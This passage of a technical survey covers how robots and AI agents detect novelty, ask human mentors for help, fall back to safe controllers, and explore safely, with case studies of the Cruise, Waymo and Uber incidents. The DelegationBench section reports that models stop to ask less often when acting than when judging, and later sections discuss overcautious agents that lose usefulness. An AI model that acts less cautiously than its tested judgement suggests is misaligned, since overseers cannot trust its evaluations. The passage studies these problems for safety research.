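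The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration, using 400 example scenarios with known answers. For the robot to succeed in 75% of tasks, they choose a threshold that keeps the correct option in at least 75% of similar scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest probability the model gives to a correct action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

In 50 trials with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks, close to the target of 75%. Without help, the success rate was 38%. The robot asked for help in 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method with a similar success rate asked in 72% of steps and in every trial.

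KnowNo's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, but the number of questions does. In a separate kitchen task, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar situations in which help may matter most.

### Benchmarks for handing over control

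*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must decide when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. The agent trains without the expert and then faces a changed environment. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 0.5 per step and α is 0.4, the reduction is 0.2 per step. At α = 1, an agent that always delegates receives a net reward of about 0 on average.

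The researchers also had to choose settings for each method without access to the expert or the test environment, so they trained a weaker version of the agent and used the original as a stand-in for the expert. They compared 23 methods, some based on OOD detection, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and a large gap remained between their results and those of a policy trained under the test conditions.

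Language-model agents have similar problems. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who supplies the missing information if the question is specific enough. The table shows how often four models from early 2026 completed a task in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps they asked about.

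| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

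The completion rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap. An agent with an independent 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only 41% of the time. But the models also missed many individual gaps, and often about half of their questions were irrelevant.

Most gaps in the information became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, so asking everything at the start wouldn't have worked. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions and penalised needless ones improved a smaller model, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. However, the benchmark tests only whether agents notice missing information, not danger.

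A model may also recognise that it should ask and then act anyway. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 scenarios, and every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Testing a model's judgement with questions can therefore overestimate how cautiously it will act.

### Slow, overloaded and fallible mentors

In Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A real mentor may take several minutes, and a robot on a moving walkway can't wait that long. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rules for transferring control should account for delays, whether a person is available, and whether an action is reversible.

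Delays get worse when many agents share a mentor. Suppose questions arrive at random and take one minute to answer on average, with a lot of variation. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of nine minutes before the mentor starts on a question if 54 arrive per hour, and three minutes if 45 do. So if one in six of the 54 questions is needless, removing those would cut the average wait for the rest, including urgent ones, by two-thirds.

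*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a version of this problem in which agents can search for missing information or ask a person for it. For an agent that has finished its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent with other work left may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits, but asking sooner increases the demand on the person.

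Mentors also make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues allow for this, but their guarantee is only relative to the mentor. A mentor with a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds. An agent with a regret of 0.01 could have a 36% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

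They also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, which a tired or distracted person may not do. Because the agent stores the answers, one wrong answer may lead it to repeat the mistake on similar inputs without asking again. KnowNo's guarantee likewise assumes that the person always chooses correctly among the options. The experiments with CoinRun and HiL-Bench used simulated mentors that answered immediately and never got tired, so they don't show how well these agents would perform with an unreliable human mentor.

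## What should the agent do once it detects novelty?

An agent that detects novelty needs a fallback behaviour that is safe in its current state, and no single behaviour is safe in every state. A cleaning robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone will fall if it stops its motors in flight.

Stopping is the simplest fallback. *GONet* (2018) uses a network that predicts from camera images whether a robot can safely drive ahead as an emergency stop switch to prevent collisions and falls down stairs. An agent can also continue more cautiously. In the simulations of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), an agent identified unfamiliar pedestrians and avoided them more cautiously than an agent that did not account for uncertainty. Another option is to return to an earlier state, as in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), which adds a failure predictor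 and a recovery controller to an existing robot policy.

Sometimes the agent should gather information first. If something blocks a robot arm's view of its target, a new camera angle may help, but if someone has moved the target, the arm has to correct its motion. In *ForkCast* (2026), the robot chooses between continuing and several prepared repairs before each new batch of actions.

Each of these fallbacks can make things worse in some states. Backing up is dangerous if a forklift is behind the robot, and getting a new camera angle takes time the robot may not have. Engineers can't check a fallback in states they haven't thought of, but they can choose one whose safety doesn't depend on what they failed to foresee. For example, braking before an obstacle works whether it is a bucket or a cat, as long as the robot can measure the free space ahead and its wheels grip the floor.

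### Switching to a verified controller

Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simpler, verified one. The learned controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks whether the verified controller could still keep the system safe after the next action. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the verified controller before that action is taken. The system then stays safe however badly the learned controller performs, provided that the monitor, the verified controller and the assumptions used to verify them are sound.

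Suppose the cleaning robot drives at speed v, brakes at a rate a, and the monitor checks it every Δt seconds. The learned controller may stay in charge only while the free distance ahead is more than

v × Δt + v² / (2a).

At 1 metre per second, with a = 1 metre per second squared and ten checks a second, this is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 metres. If fresh wax reduces a to 0.25, the robot needs 2.1 metres, and the controller will drive it into the wall because its verification, though correct, assumed a = 1.

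The robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) has a neural network that predicts collisions from camera images. It uses these predictions as long as an autoencoder can reconstruct the images accurately. When the reconstruction error is high, the robot treats the images as unfamiliar, ignores the network and reverts to a cautious prior behaviour.

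In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In new ones, it slowed to the cautious behaviour and collected training data so that it could drive faster there later. The robot gains speed by predicting what lies beyond its view. Most conventional planners consider only actions within the part of the map the robot has already seen, as Richter explains in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*. His thesis also reports collision-free driving at up to twice the speed of such planners, but with a separate method.

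Richter and Roy conclude that such a robot can be deployed anywhere, whatever its training. That holds only if the autoencoder notices every dangerous novelty and the cautious behaviour is still safe when the robot switches to it. The second condition is harder to meet at speed, because a robot that drives 50% faster needs 2.25 times the distance to stop. If it needs 2 metres at the cautious speed, it needs 4.5 metres at the higher one. At that higher speed, if the images first look unfamiliar 3 metres from a wall, the cautious controller takes over too late to stop the robot. Detectors often raise alarms late, as the robot-arm tests showed. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) reports better detection on driving images by first highlighting the parts of the image that matter to the driving network, but this doesn't shorten the stopping distance.

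### Keeping a fallback within reach

The alternative is to plan ahead so that a safe fallback is always available. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, consider a delivery drone that finds its position with a camera. If the vision system fails over a busy road, landing at once would be a disaster. They therefore define a recovery set X_R, a set of states in which a simple recovery policy π_R can keep the drone safe indefinitely:

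f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every allowed disturbance w.

Here f gives the next state, g(x) is what the remaining reliable sensors measure, and w could be a gust of wind within known limits. A drone that has landed in a field satisfies the condition, because it can switch off its motors and stay there without knowing where it is.

At each step, the controller does the following:

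1. It plans an ordinary route and a fallback route that ends in the recovery set. The two routes must start with the same action.
2. It takes that action.
3. If there is no alarm, it plans again. If there is one, it follows the rest of the fallback route.

Because both routes start with the same action, the drone can still complete the fallback one step later. In a simulation with a perfect monitor, the drone approached a road while keeping a landing site on the near side within reach. It slowed down, then crossed only after finding a route to a landing site on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed had to land on the road.

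The researchers also tested an imperfect monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they ran 900 tests. With the permitted risk set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have failed.

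The probability that this monitor misses the first serious vision error is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + shift,

where δ is a risk level that the engineers choose, n is the number of calibration runs that contained such an error, and the last term measures how much the errors in use differ from those in calibration. To guarantee a risk of 5%, the engineers need at least 20 runs with errors, or the monitor will simply trigger every time. For 1%, they need at least 100. If a new kind of error appears, the shift can be as large as 1, and the guarantee is then worthless. It suits an aircraft that is about to operate in a climate its engineers can sample, and not a hazard that nobody thought of. The aircraft also can't return to normal operation after an alarm.

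### Time to decide

Many novelties are harmless, so a robot that always uses its fallback will abandon many tasks unnecessarily. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to judge whether a novelty matters. A small model first turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored descriptions of normal operation, which takes about 0.03 seconds. If no stored description is similar, a larger model decides whether to continue or which of several recovery plans to use.

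A flying drone keeps moving while the larger language model works. The planner therefore maintains a route to each recovery region and keeps the routes identical for the longest time the model could take to answer. In practice, the drone slows down so that it can still reach every region. In 500 simulated scenarios with 1.5 seconds allowed for the answer, it always reached the region that the model picked. A planner that kept a fallback but ignored the delay did so 23% of the time, and one that planned its recovery only after detecting danger did so 15% of the time.

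These rates don't show whether the model picked well. In a separate text-based test, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and intervened needlessly in 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models may do better. The delay is a more lasting problem, because the guarantee fails if the answer takes longer than planned. In the hardware tests, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres in that time, though it could hover instead, which an aeroplane can't do.

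### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

In both of these methods, engineers specify the safe regions in advance. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, instead have a robot learn what to avoid from a world model, a network that predicts how its camera images, in compressed form, will change with its actions. Their safety margin for a predicted state is

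min{ℓ, κ × (ε − u)},

where ℓ is negative for failures the model knows about, u measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the last transition, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement, and κ is a positive constant. A plan is roughly as good as its lowest margin. If the best available plan after the next action would still have a negative margin, the filter overrides the action with a learned fallback.

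Suppose the world model wrongly predicts a safe crossing of the rug that hides an open floor panel, with ℓ = 0.8 throughout. If u is 0.9 during the crossing, ε is 0.5 and κ is 1, the margin falls to −0.4 and the filter rejects the crossing. The filter has to score the transition because the predicted end state looks familiar. Seo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a world model with no data on a car entering a forbidden region predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

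In tests in simulation and on a real, human-controlled robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, the filter reportedly detected risks early and proposed safe, familiar actions. However, nobody has verified the fallback, which comes from the same world model as the monitor, so both can fail if the ensemble's members share a mistake. As with *MOReL*, the method also gives little guidance to a robot already in an unfamiliar place, where every action may have a negative margin.

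Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. It can't account for information that the compressed images leave out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the encoder doesn't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, the filter has to block both or allow both.

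The starting state is especially important for humanoid robots, since one that freezes in mid-stride will fall over. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, train a monitor to predict whether a particular fallback can still prevent a fall. This is more useful than predicting whether the state is new, because it takes account of what the fallback can do. The monitor treats a state as unrecoverable if its prediction is very uncertain. It also worked on a real Unitree G1 robot without further training.

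A robot's ordinary policy is often a poor fallback. *RoboRecover* (2026) started policies from points where a task had already gone wrong. When the scene had changed as the arm approached an object, three of the policies recovered in 12%, 24% and 50% of cases. *SEVI* (2026) trains a separate recovery policy, partly by imitating demonstrated corrections. The recovery policy takes over when the main policy proposes an action that is risky or poorly supported by data, and hands control back once the main policy's proposals are acceptable again.

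### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked only slightly before it hit her too. It then stopped, but according to Fortune (2024), its software classified the accident as a side impact and the taxi started to pull over with the woman trapped between its wheels. Cruise confirmed that this manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

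Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The robotaxi's system failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

The taxi had therefore recognised that a collision had happened, so a better alarm alone would not have prevented the dragging. The mistake was choosing a fallback that depended on the perception that had just failed. Pulling over, which Nasvytis and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars, makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. A more pessimistic rule would keep the car still after any collision unless reliable sensors showed that nobody was under it. This rule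 would sometimes block a lane for several minutes, and it would need exceptions, such as for a car on a railway crossing.

Most of the changes reported afterwards were to Cruise's operations. California suspended the company's driverless licence on 24 October, according to Luu's summary of the investigation that Cruise commissioned, and General Motors shut down the taxi service during a safety investigation.

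### When a whole fleet stops

Waymo's engineers had foreseen that its driverless taxis would meet dark traffic lights, as they did during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat these lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first, which Autonomous Vehicle International says comes from a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

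Waiting a few seconds for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, because other cars seldom need help at the same moment. When many cars do need help at once, the waits can become very long, and testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help twice a day at random times, and five operators who each take a minute per request. Requests arrive at about 1.4 a minute, so an operator is nearly always free. If a power cut makes every car ask at once, the operators need 200 minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits more than an hour and a half.

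A reachable fallback can still fail if each car in a fleet plans alone. The proof for the recovery set covers only disturbances within known limits, and a street full of other stopped cars may exceed them. Thirty cars might all plan to stop at a kerb with space for one. Even if every stopped car is safe, together they can block an ambulance. A fleet therefore needs a fallback that is safe for the cars jointly, with limits on how many stop in one place. It also needs enough staff, or simple enough local rules, to cope when all the cars call for help at once.

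Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since been giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and it said it would improve its emergency procedures. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

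Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but some of the eliminated requests may have been useful. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions that day, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal.

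## How much usefulness does caution cost, and can the cost fall with time?

Waymo had to decide how many confirmation requests were worth the delays they caused, and designers of any agent that stops in unfamiliar situations face the same decision. If engineers know how likely harm is, they can calculate when a stop is worthwhile, but nobody knows that probability for an unforeseen hazard. The loss of usefulness from caution can shrink as the agent gathers data, provided it can do so safely.

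### When a stop is worth its cost

The reject option described earlier is known as Chow's rule, after work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. A classifier abstains when its highest label probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining and a wrong label has a loss of 1. The same reasoning applies to actions. If an action has a probability q of causing a loss H, and stopping has a loss of c, the agent should stop when

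q × H > c, or equivalently q > c / H.

Suppose a cleaning robot loses 1 point if it stops and 10,000 points if there is a fire. It should stop whenever the probability of a fire is above 1 in 10,000. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the rejection cost, here the loss from stopping, depend on the input. For example, stopping on a railway crossing is worse than stopping in an empty corridor.

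The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing them exactly is impossible in practice. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, the classifier only has to determine whether a label's probability is above 0.8, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore train a yes-or-no classifier for each label and penalise a wrong "yes" four times as much as a wrong "no". Each classifier then learns to output "yes" only when its label's probability is above 0.8, and the system abstains if none outputs "yes".

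This doesn't help with an unknown unknown, because the training data still contain only familiar cases. If the robot has never seen a fire, the observed frequency of fires is 0, so under the rule it carries on. If it instead starts by treating every probability of fire as equally likely, its first estimate is 1/2, so it stops. The data support neither estimate. Default pessimism means assuming that q is above c/H in every unfamiliar state.

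### Error and coverage

Engineers can also choose a threshold by testing. They rank the test inputs by confidence, let the classifier answer only the most confident ones, and plot its error rate on those against coverage. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 objects. The last two columns add the loss from wrong answers to the loss from abstentions.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | Total loss, c = 0.1 | Total loss, c = 0.2 |
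|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 6.0% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3% | 40 | 50 |
| 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 36 | 56 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 55 | 105 |

The best coverage is 80% if the penalty for an abstention is 0.1 and 90% if it is 0.2. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* explains that the error rate usually falls as coverage falls because a classifier abstains where it would otherwise make relatively many mistakes.

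Novel objects can reverse this pattern. Suppose engineers add ten cats to the test, and the classifier labels each one a rag with more confidence than it has in any familiar object. The error rate is then 6.9% at full coverage and at least 9.9% at 10% coverage, because the ten cats are among the 101 objects that the classifier still labels. If the test contains no cats, the curve doesn't show this. The curve also ignores how serious each error is, so washing a cat counts the same as misplacing a bucket.

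### Rare hazards and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose one state in 10,000 is a novel hazard, and a detector catches 95% of hazards with a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 states there are 10 hazards, so the detector raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 5,000 false ones. Only one alarm in 527 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

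The detector may still be worth using. With the losses above, the agent would lose 100,000 points to ten fires without the detector and about 10,000 on average with it, half from missed hazards and half from stops, assuming that every true alarm prevents a fire. But if hazards are rarer than about one state in 190,000, the detector loses more points than it saves, and nobody knows how common unforeseen hazards are. Harmless novelties add to the losses, since the detectors tested on a robot arm also flagged most of the changed episodes that had no accident.

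Consecutive states are often alike, which changes these counts. If a reflection on the floor triggers 50 alarms in a row, the robot stops once, so 5,000 false alarms might mean only 100 stops. The ten hazardous states might likewise all come from one open floor panel that stays in view for a second. The detector would almost certainly flag the panel at least once if its errors were independent, but it may miss it all ten times if the panel looks like a rug from every angle.

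False alarms can also cluster by day. Suppose low sunlight triggers constant false alarms on one day in 20, and the other days have none. The average false alarm rate is 5%, but a ten-day test has a 60% chance of including no low-sunlight days.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for an alarm to persist. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about one time in 8,000. But the long reflection would still stop the robot, and waiting would delay its response to a real hazard.

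### The Tempe crash

Uber built a delay of this kind into its self-driving test cars. On 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's system had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
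| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way, which is the opposite of default pessimism. A more cautious design could have treated the repeated label changes as a sign of unfamiliarity and slowed the car. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that 2.6 seconds before the impact,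 the car still had room to stop.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed emergency braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Without the delay, and within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it would have hit her at roughly 30.

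The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. But it found that the delay reduced safety, especially combined with the decision not to brake when braking could only soften a crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's own braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

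The fallback was a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber already knew about the hazard, because its operators had reported pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the delay may have done little to make the cars more useful, but the evidence comes from tests at up to 25 miles per hour, whereas the earlier limit was 45.

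### The learning trap

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar never gathers the data that could show it is safe. Suppose the robot has never crossed a certain carpet and at first treats all accident probabilities as equally likely. Its estimated risk starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/(n + 2) after n safe crossings. It would need about 10,000 safe crossings to reach the threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the rule forbids the first one. If the detour takes three minutes a day, the robot loses 18 hours a year, indefinitely. Because it never has an accident on the carpet, its caution may even look successful.

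The trap depends on what the agent learns when it abstains. A KWIK learner gets the true answer after each abstention, and so does a robot that asks a mentor, though this takes up the mentor's time. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting where the learner sees the true label only if it predicts. It can then calculate the loss of every candidate rule, but when it abstains, it can do so only for the rules that would also have abstained. The paper's algorithm chooses among the rules partly at random, so it sometimes predicts where a more cautious learner would abstain, and learns from the result. This works when a mistake does little harm, but not when it could be catastrophic.

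An agent can stop exploring too soon even if it isn't pessimistic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that this step never comes. The second action is worth trying at the start. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the agent believes it has less than a 1% chance of ever being rewarded for it. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so an agent that maximizes its expected reward never tries it again.

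### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues also prove that an agent that explores enough to avoid this trap will run into others. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program can describe, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. If the real environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, then any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

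Suppose the robot has driven off a loading dock ten times, survived, and decided never to do it again. Some possible environment matches everything it has observed but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh fall. The robot has to drive off again to be optimal in that environment. The same argument applies after every later fall, so it must keep driving off the dock forever. If each fall has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 falls is below 1%.

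Like Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee, this definition of optimality doesn't rule out permanent damage. If the agent has to be optimal only on average over time, the result is slightly weaker.

The theorem covers agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An engineer who knows that falling off a dock never leads to endless reward can build that knowledge in, so the robot doesn't need to try it. Exploration can therefore still be safe, but only if the agent has some prior knowledge about which actions are dangerous or someone else takes the risk. Cohen and colleagues choose the second option, proposing an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act.

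### Expanding the safe region

One useful kind of prior knowledge is that nearby states are about equally safe. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this to search for good settings, such as those of a drone's controller, without testing an unsafe one. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to agents that have to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts in a small set of safe states and classifies another state s as safe if some state s′ in the set satisfies

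l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of how safe s′ is, L is the maximum rate at which safety can change with distance, d is the distance between the states, and h is the minimum acceptable safety.

Suppose the robot needs a grip of at least 0.3, and grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre. If the grip where it stands is at least 0.5, every point within 2 metres is safe. The robot can drive to the edge of this area, measure again and extend it. If the grip there is only 0.32, it can extend the area by only 20 centimetres, so its steps get shorter as it nears danger. If a patch of fresh wax starts abruptly, grip changes faster than assumed and the robot may slide.

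SafeMDP also requires a safe route to each new state and a safe route back. Among the states that could enlarge the safe set, it visits the one whose safety is most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes a safe starting set, a limit on how abruptly safety changes, and a finite number of states with known, predictable movements between them. The agent never explores a safe room that it can reach only through an unsafe corridor, so it never regains whatever usefulness it loses by staying out.

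The algorithm controlled a simulated rover on real terrain data from Mars, where slopes above 30° were too steep for the rover to climb. The rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the need for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit drove over the edge of a crater.

The rover used much narrower safety margins than the theorem requires. In the theorem, the margin is √β standard deviations, where

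β = 2B + 300γ × log³(t/δ),

B limits how irregular the safety function is, γ measures how much t observations can reveal about it, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 observations, δ = 5% and γ = 1, the theorem requires a margin of more than 360 standard deviations. The rover test used 1.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the rover's safety, though the test is evidence that the approach can work.

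### Reversible steps, simulation and recent work

A return route lets an agent try an unfamiliar area a little at a time. A robot could put one wheel on a carpet, measure its grip and back off. This is useful evidence only if a small step is representative of a larger one, which isn't always true. A rug over an open floor panel, for example, may feel solid at its edge. The agent also has to know in advance that it can go back. Even if it can, backing off may not undo its effects on the building, such as solvent it has spilled on the floor.

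SafeMDP assumes the agent knows how its actions move it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) drops this assumption. Its agent keeps a set of possible dynamics and follows only plans that are safe under all of them. It collects data where its uncertainty is still above a chosen level. As the data rule out possible dynamics, the safe region can grow. The agent still has to start in a region known to be safe.

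*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar idea easier to compute by drawing a finite number of possible dynamics and requiring each policy to be safe under every one. The agent follows the policy with the highest predicted reward if that policy would also provide enough new information. Otherwise, it must choose a more informative safe policy. As data accumulate, the sampled dynamics become more alike and the agent can use policies it previously had to reject. Vignola and colleagues report safe and efficient learning in simulation and on a real robot.

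The guarantee needs at least

M = log δ / log(1 − e^(−k))

samples, where δ is the permitted probability that no sample is close to the true dynamics. The number k grows with the number of state variables, the required accuracy and the possible error of the starting model. With δ = 5%, M is about 66,000 if k is 10 and about 1.5 billion if k is 20. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

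The guarantee also limits only the expected cost of each episode, so it doesn't rule out any particular accident. If a fall counts for 100 points and the limit is 1 point, a policy can have a 1% chance of a fall in each episode and still meet the limit, and the chance of at least one fall grows with the number of episodes.

Vignola and colleagues suggest that the starting model could come from a simulator, where the agent can fall down a staircase without damage. The designers must supply a limit on how far the simulator can differ from reality, and at least one policy that is safe under every difference within that limit. Loosening the limit makes such a policy harder to find, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real difference exceeds the limit. Real data can reveal simulator errors in places the agent has visited, but they can't confirm that the limit holds in places it still avoids.
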